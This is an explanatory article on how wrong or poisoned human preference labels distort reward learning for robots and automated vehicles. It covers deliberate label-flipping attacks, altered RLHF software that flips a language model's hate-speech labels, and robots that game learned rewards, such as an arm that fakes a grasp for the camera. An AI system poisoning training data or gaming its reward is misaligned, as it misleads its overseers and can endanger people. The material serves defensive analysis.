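# Corrupted human preference data in robot and vehicle reward learning

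## How robots and vehicles learn a reward from human comparisons

Preference-based reward learning trains robots and automated vehicles from human judgements. People watch two short recordings of a machine moving and pick the better one. One algorithm fits a scoring function to their answers, and another adjusts the machine's behaviour until it scores well. Researchers have trained simulated walking robots, robot arms and cars this way, and chatbot developers use the same technique, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback.

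Training defines good behaviour only by the fitted score. If the answers used to fit it are wrong, through carelessness or malice, the machine can learn to be good at something dangerous. How much damage a wrong answer does depends on how the score is calculated from the answers, and for small cases one can do that calculation by hand.

### Why engineers ask for comparisons

A car that comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road can squeeze past, swing wide across the centre line, or wait. The *state* is the positions and speeds of the car, the cyclist and the oncoming traffic at one moment. An *action* is a steering and speed command. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as five seconds of driving, and the *policy* is the rule that turns each state into an action. A *reward* is a number that scores each step. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to push the policy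 towards trajectories with the largest total reward.

An engineer could write the reward by hand, adding points for progress and subtracting them for driving near a cyclist, crossing a lane line or braking hard. Each item is sensible, but weighting them against each other is hard because nobody knows how many seconds of delay ten centimetres of clearance is worth.

Published attempts to write driving rewards by hand have gone badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used rewards from the research literature to compare a trip in which the car crashes halfway with one in which it stays parked. They could work out the totals for nine reward functions, and seven scored the crash higher. They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured leaving it parked. Even under the strictest reward, the car could crash about 2,000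 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old does. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where unsafe driving hardly matters.) All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

People who can't score a trajectory consistently can often tell immediately which of two is better. For example, they can prefer a car that passes a cyclist at two metres to one that passes at half a metre without deciding how much the extra clearance is worth.

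Two papers did the most to turn this into a working method. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated driving, because people find an aggressive manoeuvre hard to demonstrate and even harder to score. The software generated each pair of trajectories so that the answer would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. With 700 human comparisons per task, their simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. They also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

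In early driving work, engineers still chose the features that made up the reward. In Basu, Singhal and Dragan's *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the reward was a weighted sum of seven hand-picked features, including distance from the lane centre, distance to other cars, and speed, and the comparisons set only the weights. None of the features covered cyclists, so no number of comparisons could have made the reward sensitive to them. Katz, Maleki and colleagues' *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) added a feature that a neural network learns from the comparisons. With this feature added, the reward predicted people's choices better than it did with the hand-coded features alone.

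### From pairs to a policy

Training starts by recording the current policy as it drives, usually in simulation. Software cuts the recordings into clips, and human raters compare them in pairs. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. They trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

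Next, raters label the pairs. In the 2017 experiments, a rater could choose either clip, call them equal, or say they couldn't be compared. The average answer took three to five seconds. The software counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and discarded the incomparable pairs.

Then comes the fit. The *reward model* is a function, today normally a neural network, that gives every trajectory a score. To connect scores with choices, engineers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write R(A) for the total reward of trajectory A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

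P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The predicted chance that a person prefers the option with the higher reward depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Gaps of 2 and 3 give 88% and 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins.

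Fitting means choosing the reward model that makes the observed labels as probable as possible, or equivalently the one that minimises the loss

loss = −Σ log P(preferred ≻ other)

with the sum running over all labelled pairs. If the model gives a choice 73% and the rater makes that choice, the label adds 0.31 to the loss. The opposite choice adds 1.31. So the fit shifts most in response to labels that contradict it.

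Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the fitted reward. The process then repeats, because the changed policy gets into situations that no rater has judged. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start of training, the resulting policies sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

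### What a flipped label does

Suppose people compare a wide pass of a cyclist with a close one ten times and prefer the wide pass eight times. If p is the fitted probability of preferring the wide pass, the loss is −8 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. The fitted reward for the wide pass is therefore ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than for the close pass.

Flipping two of the eight changes the count to six to four and reduces the gap to ln(6/4) = 0.41. A third flip makes the count five to five, and the gap disappears. A fourth makes it four to six and the gap −0.41, so the reward model scores the close pass higher. The fitting procedure runs as before, and the data look like an ordinary split of opinion.

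Flipped labels can change the car's behaviour without changing the sign of the reward for clearance. Suppose that passing wide means waiting for an oncoming van, and that the delay lowers the reward by 0.8. With the clean labels, clearance adds 1.39, so the car waits. After two flips it adds only 0.41, so the car squeezes through.

Engineers can allow for some error in the formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate however obvious the choice. In the cyclist example, this assumption raises the gap for eight out of ten from 1.39 to 1.61, and four flips give a gap of −0.45. Both gaps are slightly further from zero than they would be without the assumption, but the preference reverses after the same number of flips.

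The example with ten labels and one gap is simplified, because a neural network doesn't store a separate number for each manoeuvre. Flipped labels for passing cyclists may also shift the scores for passing pedestrians or parked cars, by amounts that this arithmetic can't predict.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it for language models. They began with the usual goal, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference policy π₀, normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The best policy for that goal has a known form: π(A) is proportional to π₀(A) · exp(R(A)/β). Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy, as R(A) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) plus a term that depends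 only on the starting situation. Two options that share a starting situation share that term, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry gap. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on the labels, where A is the preferred option, B the other one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)):

loss = −Σ log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

The flipped-label arithmetic still applies because the quantity inside σ is still a reward gap. Rafailov and colleagues show that each label's effect on the policy is proportional to how badly the current fit misorders that pair. At a gap of 1.39, a label for the close pass therefore has four times the effect of a label for the wide one.

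*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) adapted DPO to robot diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random numbers and refining them repeatedly. Raters compare whole trajectories, and the method assumes that each step of the preferred trajectory is better than the matching step of the other. Under this assumption, one flipped label on a pair of hundred-step trajectories produces a hundred wrong comparisons.

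### Four problems that look alike

Papers on this subject use "noisy preferences" for several different problems. These problems need different remedies, but researchers often can't tell from a log of labels which one they have.

Label noise consists of wrong labels that nobody intended, such as when a rater clicks the wrong clip or doesn't notice the cyclist. The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for some inconsistency. If two clips' rewards differ by 1, it predicts that raters will prefer the lower-reward clip 27% of the time. Vatsa and colleagues therefore reserve the term "corrupted preference labels" for flips and mistakes beyond what the formula predicts. Noise is also probably uneven. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes raters who err more often when the two clips are similar, and notes that filters designed for evenly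 spread mistakes have trouble catching these errors. For the car, the confusing pairs might be passes at 1.0 and 1.3 metres, where the reward most needs to be right.

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define preference poisoning as a deliberate attack in which someone leaves the recordings alone but flips up to B labels, the attack budget, to raise or lower the score of chosen outcomes. Unlike random noise, these flips are targeted. If four of the ten cyclist labels are flipped at random, on average about three of the flips hit votes for the wide pass and one hits a vote for the close pass, so the wide pass still leads, 5.6 to 4.4. An attacker who flips four votes for the wide pass puts the close pass ahead, 6 to 4. Random flipping can't be expected to reverse the preference unless it affects more than half of all labels, so a system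 that tolerates 30% random noise in a test may still fail under a much smaller attack.

Wu and colleagues also point out that preferences have no gold standard to check against. Even a person who screens the labels by hand can mistake a poisoned label for an unusual preference.

Some unusual tastes are real. The eight-to-two count could come from a single rater who wavers, or from eight people who always want a wide pass and two commuters who always want to save time. The formula returns 1.39 in both cases because the standard fit treats different people's answers as noisy readings of one true preference, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper about language models, explains. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both patterns in large collections of robot labels, where raters contradict one another and may also contradict their own earlier answer on an identical pair.

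Asking the same person the same question twice helps to separate annotation noise from disagreement between people. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want robots to act in social situations, does this and counts only a participant's inconsistency with their own earlier answers as noise.

Honest disagreement between users does harm when training averages their preferences. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that a single shared policy often neglects minority preferences, while a separate policy for every user leaves the manufacturer with too many to validate. They sort users into a few groups with one reward model each, and have tried this on simulated walking robots. Grouping doesn't settle what the car should do about the two commuters. Their labels accurately report what they want, but whoever sets the car's safety limits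 has to decide whether it may drive that way.

Researchers sometimes confuse random labeling errors with judgments made by a different standard, or at least can't always separate the two. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the built-in reward on two data sets for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of pairs in one set and 55% in the other, which the paper attributes to noise. But random clicking would contradict the reward in about 50% of pairs, so unless the samples are small, 60% suggests that the raters were judging by something other than the built-in reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests reward learning on both synthetic and crowd-sourced labels, and raises the possibility that the crowd-sourced labels mix several preferences.

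The last problem can arise even when every label is correct. Suppose that in every training pair, the car that passes wide also crosses the centre line, and the raters all choose the wide pass because it leaves more clearance. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, which records the rater's choice but not the reason for it. A reward model can therefore fit the labels perfectly by rewarding crossing the line, and it will then give high scores to crossing it on an empty road.

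Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested in simulation whether a reward model would confuse colour with size. A robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. The reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54%, about chance, after the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, which means the model usually preferred the wrong cube.

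The more alarming case, also in simulation, is a feeding robot. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons that they labelled using a known true reward. The model for the feeding task predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly. But in nearly all the training clips the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The policy trained on it moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward scored it more than twice as high as the better policy. On an arm-scratching task, the reward model predicted 92.8% of unseen comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on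 it succeeded in 1% of attempts.

An audit would have found no errors in those labels, and a high score on held-out comparisons would have seemed to justify approving the system. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, making some labels wrong, the same failure got worse.

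## Finding where human judgements enter training

The first step in assessing what false labels could do to a particular car or robot is to find the labels, which are rarely all in one file. They include scores from paid raters, moments when a test driver grabbed the wheel, and tags that an engineer attached to a batch of recordings. An inventory records, for each kind of judgement, who gives it, what form it takes, how many there are, and which part of training it affects.

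The inventory should also record how close each method has come to real use. A few methods run in customers' vehicles, some have moved a real machine under supervision, and many have only run in simulation. Driving research also relies on a weaker test, which compares a planned path with a recording of real traffic. The planned path is never driven, so the surrounding cars can't react to it and a bad plan can't cause a crash.

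### How Waymo's raters score a scene

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, gives an unusually detailed account of how people judge driving. It describes 4,021 recorded segments of 20 seconds each, chosen because they show something rare, such as a cyclist losing control or an animal standing in the road.

People influence this data well before they score anything. Software first searches the driving logs for rare events, and human reviewers then discard whatever looks ordinary. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the software kept about 0.1% and the reviewers kept 30% of that. Next, a rater watches each video, picks the earliest frame where the event is visible, and writes down the reason for the choice. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the car over the next five seconds, and software narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer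 than 12. The rater selects three paths from that set, and the rest are never rated. At least one of the three must be a good response to the situation, while the other two should show different and possibly worse behaviour.

The rater then scores each of the three paths from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 for a violation of safety, traffic law or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Deductions add up, and the rater may take off more if a path has several faults at once.

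The fixed deductions are mild. The safety criterion covers collisions and near misses, yet a path whose only fault is a safety violation scores 8, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and hesitates. A path with two major violations scores 6, the lowest score Waymo treats as safe and feasible, and a path with all five faults still scores 2. A real collision would probably involve more than one fault, and the rater could then deduct extra. But the rubric doesn't specify how large that extra deduction should be, so how much worse a crash scores than a slow drive depends largely on the rater. An inventory should list the discretionary deduction separately from the fixed ones.

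Waymo released the ratings for the 479 validation segments, 1,437 scores in all. It held back the ratings for 1,505 more segments to run a public competition, and the 2,037 training segments come without ratings. Xu and colleagues don't report how many people rated each scene, so a score of 8 could be one person's opinion or the agreed view of several, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

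### From three ratings to a score for any path

A policy's plan will almost never match one of the three rated paths exactly, so Xu and colleagues score it by comparing it with the rated paths at three and five seconds ahead. They draw a rectangle, called the trust region, around each rated path. If the path starts at 11 metres per second (40 km/h) or faster, the plan may be up to 1 metre off to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind at three seconds, and up to 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. The limits shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values for a car that is barely moving.

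A plan inside the rectangle receives the full rating of that path. Outside it, the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the plan's deviation divided by the permitted deviation, using whichever direction is worse. Compared with a path rated 10, a plan that exceeds the limit by 25% scores 10 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.6, and one that exceeds it by 40% scores 4. The software scores the plan against all three rated paths, keeps the best score at each of the two moments, and averages the two. It raises any average below 4 to 4, and the result is the Rater Feedback Score.

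Both the trust region and the floor discard some of the information in the raters' scores. Suppose a car approaches a cyclist at 11 metres per second, and a rater gives 10 to a path that passes with 1.5 metres of clearance. A plan that passes with half a metre is one metre from the rated path, just inside the trust region at three seconds. If it also stays within the limits at five seconds, it scores 10. It would still score 10 if a rater had given the close pass a 2, because the best result counts. Raters deliberately choose different manoeuvres, so they will seldom rate two paths this close together, but a policy can still plan the close pass.

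Because of the floor, most bad plans get the same score of 4. In one of the paper's examples, all three rated paths turn left and the policy turns right, so it scores 4. A policy that closely follows a path rated 0 also scores 4, as does one that drives much more slowly than any rated path. Training on this score can teach a policy that these three plans are worse than a path rated 8, but not which of them is the most dangerous.

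The ratings are still of some use despite these losses. When Waymo ran rated paths through a simulator, the highest-rated path was also the best by the simulator's measures 82% of the time, according to the supplement to *WOD-E2E*.

### 479 frames as a training signal

Waymo designed the score as a test, but it can also serve as a reward. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used it this way to train a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in camera images and writes out a path for the car.

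Most of Poutine's training involved no ratings. The model learned by imitation from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. A larger model wrote captions explaining why the recorded car drove as it did, and nobody checked them. Only the last stage used the 479 rated frames. For each frame the model proposed eight paths, the trust-region formula scored them, and the training algorithm made the paths with above-average scores more likely. The ratings were the only signal in this stage, apart from a reward for writing the path in the right format.

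Poutine therefore uses a fixed formula to pass the human scores directly to the policy, rather than fitting a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the cyclist example, eight correct labels could outweigh two wrong ones, but here each scene has three ratings of three different paths, and the fixed formula does not check one rating against another. Working out how many of the 479 frames someone would have to falsify to cause harm requires a separate calculation.

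Reinforcement learning raised Poutine's score on the test set from 7.91 to 7.99, a small gain on a scale that runs from 4 to 10. Poutine won the 2025 competition and would have won without this stage. Most of the improvement came from imitation. On the validation set, the underlying model scored 5.59 before it had seen any driving data and 8.12 after imitation, while the recorded driving itself scored 8.13.

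The ratings can have more influence when the policy proposes more varied paths. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner called DIAL, which samples two paths for each of eight driving intents. With these 16 candidates per scene, preference learning raised its score on held-out scenes from 7.696 to 8.211. A rating can reward only a path that the policy proposes. If all eight of Poutine's proposals for a scene get the minimum score of 4, the ratings for that scene give it no information about where to steer. An inventory should therefore record how widely the policy searches as well as how many ratings there are.

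Both results come from recordings, and the test ratings follow the same rubric as the training ratings. Xu and colleagues attribute part of Poutine's success to this match between reward and test. Because of the same match, a model that learned a habit shared by all the raters, such as being too lenient about clearance, would score higher on the test.

### Takeovers as labels

Rating paths takes trained people and special software, but every test drive produces some human feedback without this extra work. A *takeover* occurs when a driver or operator corrects or replaces the machine's action. Researchers can treat it as a comparison in which the person preferred their own action to the machine's.

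Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used takeovers less directly in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted recordings that showed a driver's style, such as whether the driver overtakes a slow vehicle or stays behind it. Searching by hand was inefficient, so they sorted takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used those classes to write rules or train models to find similar scenes in a large store of driving data. Other rules located the frame in which the manoeuvre began, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, containing 78,041 frames.

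With this method, a takeover can affect the labels of scenes the driver never saw. If a driver intervened for an unrelated reason and the event ended up in the wrong class, the search could collect many clips of the wrong behaviour.

For each frame, the policy proposes eight paths and receives a higher reward for paths closer to the one the human driver took. The human judgement is in the tag that marks this driver's behaviour as worth copying, so an engineer who looked only for a file of pairwise comparisons would miss it.

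Li and colleagues asked five professional annotators to compare plans from the original and fine-tuned policies for 199 clips. In 75% of comparisons, the annotators found that the fine-tuned policy matched the requested "aggressive" style at least as well as the original. In one scene, a parked vehicle and people on foot or on bicycles were ahead of the car. The original policy mostly planned to stay behind the people, while the fine-tuned one planned to pass them in the opposite lane. Because the annotators were asked about style, even perfectly accurate answers would not show whether the pass was safe. The inventory should therefore also include the exact wording of the question that raters receive. All of these tests used recordings, and Li and colleagues report no deployment.

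Other researchers turn the takeover itself into a preference label. In *CoReVLA* (2025), Fang, Cui and colleagues had people supervise a driving policy in simulated traffic shown on the walls of a room. When someone took over, direct preference optimisation trained the policy to favour the person's action over its own.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that gets several labels from each intervention. The method predicts where the machine would have gone over the next few steps without the intervention, and assumes that the person's correction would also have been the better action at each of those steps. If the prediction covers five steps, one takeover supplies five further labels, all of them wrong if the takeover was a mistake. The number of takeovers in a log can therefore understate the number of labels they produce.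 Cai and colleagues tested the method in simulations of driving and robot arms.

### Labels that no person gave

Some preference labels come from a machine. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, describe the goal of a task in words, show a vision-language model two images of a simulated robot's progress, and ask which is closer to the goal. They drop the pairs where the model picks neither image and fit a reward model to the rest. Their tasks include folding a cloth and opening a drawer.

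Replacing human raters with a vision-language model still leaves some human judgement in place. Somebody wrote the one-sentence description of the goal, which influences every label. The model also has biases and blind spots from its own training, which the robot's developer usually didn't control. For such a system, the inventory should list the prompt, the exact model version and the number of labels it produced, because an update to the model could change all future labels at once.

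Published data sets need the same scrutiny. Tsukada Lab, a research group in Japan, built and released 74,040 driving preference sequences for direct preference optimisation, each pairing a "chosen" action with a "rejected" one. A developer who reuses such a data set also adopts the judgements behind its labels, and the label "chosen" does not show whether a judgement came from a driving instructor, a traffic rule or a language model.

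### Corrections to real robots

Physical robots have learned from human judgements too, although their developers often ask for something simpler than a comparison.

The company Physical Intelligence (2025), in *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, trained robot arms to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. After each attempt, a person marked it as a success or a failure. A separate network learned from these marks to predict how well an attempt was going, and the robot's policy learned to favour actions that improved the prediction. During some attempts, an operator also took control and corrected the robot.

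A single success mark covers a whole attempt, so a wrong mark applies to everything the robot did in it. The training procedure treats an operator's correction as a good action without checking it against the outcome. This is reasonable if operators are skilled and honest, but it also means that a bad correction becomes an example to follow.

One of the company's robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and others folded clothes in an unfamiliar home and assembled boxes for use in a factory. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the human judgements shaped the movements of real machines. It does not show that robots on general sale learn from their customers' ratings.

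### What carmakers disclose

The research systems are fairly easy to list because their developers published their methods. For cars already on public roads, outsiders have to rely on company blogs and financial filings.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes two training loops that use three systems built on the same underlying model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator creates traffic, and the Critic judges the driving. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator, and reinforcement learning rewards or penalises its actions. In the outer loop, the Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. The Simulator then tests the updated Driver, the Critic checks whether the problem has gone, and a safety review decides whether to release the new version.

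People influence this process at several points. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* mentions feedback from riders and communities, which helps the company find driving that needs work. Engineers examine the hardest cases, and expert judgement contributes to release decisions. Waymo also used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers.

Neither post mentions preference labels. Waymo doesn't disclose whether people compared or rated driving to train the Critic, how many did so, or whether a rider's complaint ever becomes a training label. Waymo ran the rating process for *WOD-E2E*, a data set it published for researchers, but that doesn't show that similar ratings train its robotaxis.

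What the Critic learned from matters because it both helps train the Driver and later checks the improvements. If the Critic had learned from ratings that were too lenient about close passes, it could encourage close passes in training and then approve the result. Waymo has a separate validation layer in the car that checks each proposed path, so a flawed Critic wouldn't be the only safeguard, but someone approving the system would still need to ask what the Critic learned from.

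Li Auto comes closer to saying that its customers' preferences shape the driving. Its annual report for 2025 says that the driving model in its cars keeps improving by "learning and adapting to users' driving styles and preferences". This is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into driving actions. The report also describes a platform that uploads records of how people drive in various situations, which the company analyses to improve the system.

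The filings say much more about simulation. Li Auto's *2025 Interim Report* (2025) attributes the model's continuing improvement to reinforcement learning in a simulated world. That model was standard in the Li i8, an electric car that Li Auto began delivering in August 2025. A newer model, MACH VLA, went into mass-produced cars in the first half of 2026, according to Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The filings don't mention ratings or takeovers when they describe how the driving models learn.

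Press reports of the company's technical presentations have the same emphasis. *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA* (Gabriella, 2025) describes a talk by Jia Peng, Li Auto's head of autonomous driving research, about large-scale reinforcement learning in a simulated world. A year later Zhan Kun, who leads the company's work on foundation models, presented the next version, and the summary by Internet Info Agency (2026) again lists reinforcement learning and a simulator. Both men also co-wrote the paper by Li and colleagues that used takeovers to find aggressive driving, so the company's driving researchers have a working method for turning takeovers into training data. It is plausible that the company uses this method in production, but the filings and these two reports don't establish that it does.

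The robotaxi developer Motional reports that larger and better data sets improved its driving comfort metrics by nearly 50%, judged partly by people's subjective feedback. It does not say that it uses this feedback as training labels. But if engineers use the scores to choose which data sets to keep, the people giving feedback still influence what the car learns.

### A compact inventory

"Recordings" in the last column means that researchers scored plans against recorded traffic, without a car carrying them out.

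| System | Who judges | Form and number | What it steers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WOD-E2E* (Xu and colleagues) | Trained raters | Three scores from 0 to 10 per scene; 1,437 published | A benchmark, or the reward for anyone who trains on it | Recordings |
| Poutine (Rowe and colleagues) | The same raters | Ratings for 479 frames | The last training stage | Recordings |
| Takeover mining (Li and colleagues) | Drivers and annotators | Six takeover classes; 78,041 selected frames | The choice of driving to imitate | Recordings |
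| CoReVLA | Drivers in a virtual environment | Takeovers | Direct preference optimisation | Simulation |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Human supervisors | Takeovers, each extended over several predicted steps | The policy | Simulation |
| RL-VLM-F | A vision-language model, following a written goal | Comparisons of two images | The reward model | Simulation |
| Physical Intelligence | Staff and operators | Success marks and corrections | The progress predictor and the policy | Real robots |
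| Waymo | Riders, communities and engineers | Feedback; use as preference labels undisclosed | The search for driving that needs work | Deployed |
| Li Auto | Drivers | Records of driving decisions; use of takeovers as labels not stated in the filings | Improvement of the driving system | Deployed |

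## Who or what can corrupt the labels, and what has gone wrong so far

False judgements can get in through any source listed in an inventory of human judgements. A threat model lists the people and faults that could introduce them, what each could change, and what access each would need. Attackers are only part of that list. Nobody meant any harm in the failures that researchers have documented so far, and in one of them every label was correct.

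### Six ways for a label to go wrong

| Source | What it could alter | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rater | Their own labels, probably most often on hard pairs | An ordinary rater's account |
| Dishonest or bribed rater | Their own labels, concentrated on chosen manoeuvres | The same account; a briber needs only contact with raters |
| Compromised labelling platform | Any label that passes through it | Control of the software or the server |
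| Tampered public data set | Labels and recordings, for everyone who downloads that copy | The ability to publish or replace the files |
| Misleading takeover | The driver's own interventions and any labels that software derives from them | A seat in a car whose takeovers feed the training |
| Faulty automatic labeller | Every label it produces, often in the same direction | None for a fault; an attacker needs control of the model or its prompt |

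Wu and colleagues describe deliberate corruption in the most detail. Their attacker can't control the recordings, because the developer usually chooses them before any rater sees them. The attacker might sign up on a crowd-work site, get a job through an outsourcing firm, pay existing raters, or infect users' devices with malware that submits false comparisons.

Each of these routes limits the attack budget. A briber has limited money, and malware reaches only the devices it infects. A developer can use the same reasoning to estimate the budget for its own system. If the busiest rater supplies 2% of the labels, bribing one rater can corrupt at most 2% of them, though an attacker who compromises a platform does not face that limit.

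Wu and colleagues also vary what the attacker knows. The best-informed attacker has the whole data set and the design of the reward model, while a weaker one sees only some of the data. For a car, an attacker could aim to raise the score of dangerous trajectories or lower the score of waiting behind a cyclist. They measure how conspicuous an attack is by how much it lowers the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs. Flipping labels for only one rare manoeuvre would barely lower that accuracy.

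Attacks through compromised training platforms have so far appeared only in research on language models. Many developers train with open-source software, and one popular package has over 8 million downloads. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025), altered training software picked out the preference labels that dealt with hate speech and flipped some or all of them. The attacker didn't need a rater's account or an advance copy of the data, because the developer supplied the data to the software. Flipping all the selected labels lowered the accuracy of one reward model from 65.7% to 59.1%, and of another from 66.7% to 63.4%. A developer who had never seen the clean figures might well accept either result. The method doesn't depend on text, so it could probably work on robot data too, but Entezami and Naseh didn't test that.

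In both papers, the attacker only flips labels. Problems with the recordings, or with how raters see them, can also corrupt the reward even when nobody flips a label.

### A grasp that only looked right

In 2017, researchers used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The raters answered honestly, but they saw the scene from one camera angle and couldn't judge depth, so the reward model learned to score grasps by how they looked from that angle. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

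Training can make this kind of error worse. Once the reward model rewards the appearance of a grasp, the policy produces more clips with that appearance, and raters approve those as well. Comparing raters wouldn't reveal the error, because they all see the same misleading picture and would probably agree. Road clips could have the same weakness. A rater watching footage from a single forward-facing camera may not be able to tell whether the car cleared a cyclist by half a metre or by a metre and a half.

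### Correct labels, wrong reward

The feeding robot moved its spoon behind the patient's head even though its labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so a better camera angle wouldn't have helped. Tien and colleagues call it *reward misidentification* when a reward model predicts unseen comparisons well but trains a bad policy.

The study's clearest example comes from its simplest task, in which a simulated arm has to move its tip to a target. The reward model predicted 96.6% of unseen comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it reached the target in 10% of attempts, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. In the test clips, the reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored the folded, spinning arm much higher than either.

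The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort the arm used. But the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the joints, which happened to correlate with the true reward in the training clips, so it learned to reward the speed of one joint. The policy improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, and it did worse the more of those inputs they left in.

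Test accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality. In some of the experiments it rose while the policy got worse, and some reward models with over 99% accuracy still failed to produce a good policy. Test pairs come from the same kind of recordings as training pairs, so they contain the same coincidences. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score as high as possible, which takes it into situations where those coincidences no longer hold.

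*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this to a known failure in CoinRun, a video game where the coin is always on the right. Policies trained on the game can learn to run right instead of getting the coin, even though the training reward is correct. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the reward itself is wrong, so more training can push the policy further from the intended behavior.

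Someone who could choose the recordings might create such a coincidence on purpose and leave every label correct. This is an inference from an accidental failure, since Tien and colleagues didn't study attacks. But it is a good reason for a developer to record who selected the recordings as well as who labelled them.

### When experts contradict the built-in reward

Human labels for the simulated hand that manipulates a pen contradicted the built-in reward in 60% and 55% of pairs. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* calls these labels exceptionally noisy, but it isn't clear that anything went wrong.

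Kim, Park and colleagues labelled the data for *Preference Transformer* (2023) themselves because they thought crowd workers might be too noisy for robot tasks. They expected this to produce "high-quality and clean labels". *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which reuses the data, describes the raters as experts who had specific criteria to follow.

Each pen data set has only 100 labelled pairs, according to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023). If the calculation used all of them, a rater who clicked at random would contradict the reward in about 50 pairs, give or take 5. A count of 55 is therefore consistent with random clicking, which would produce 60 or more about 3% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 55% from 50% would take roughly 800 pairs.

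So the percentages don't show whether the raters were guessing or judging by a different standard. They do rule out the possibility that the raters judged by the built-in reward and made occasional slips. A slip on one pair in ten would give about 10 contradictions, far fewer than 55.

A policy trained on labels that were mostly noise should do badly, but An and colleagues trained on the human labels alone and scored 76 and 75 on the two data sets, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. Two standard methods that learned from the built-in reward scored between 42 and 54. The scale itself uses the built-in reward, so training on the human labels seems to have improved performance on that reward more than training on the reward directly.

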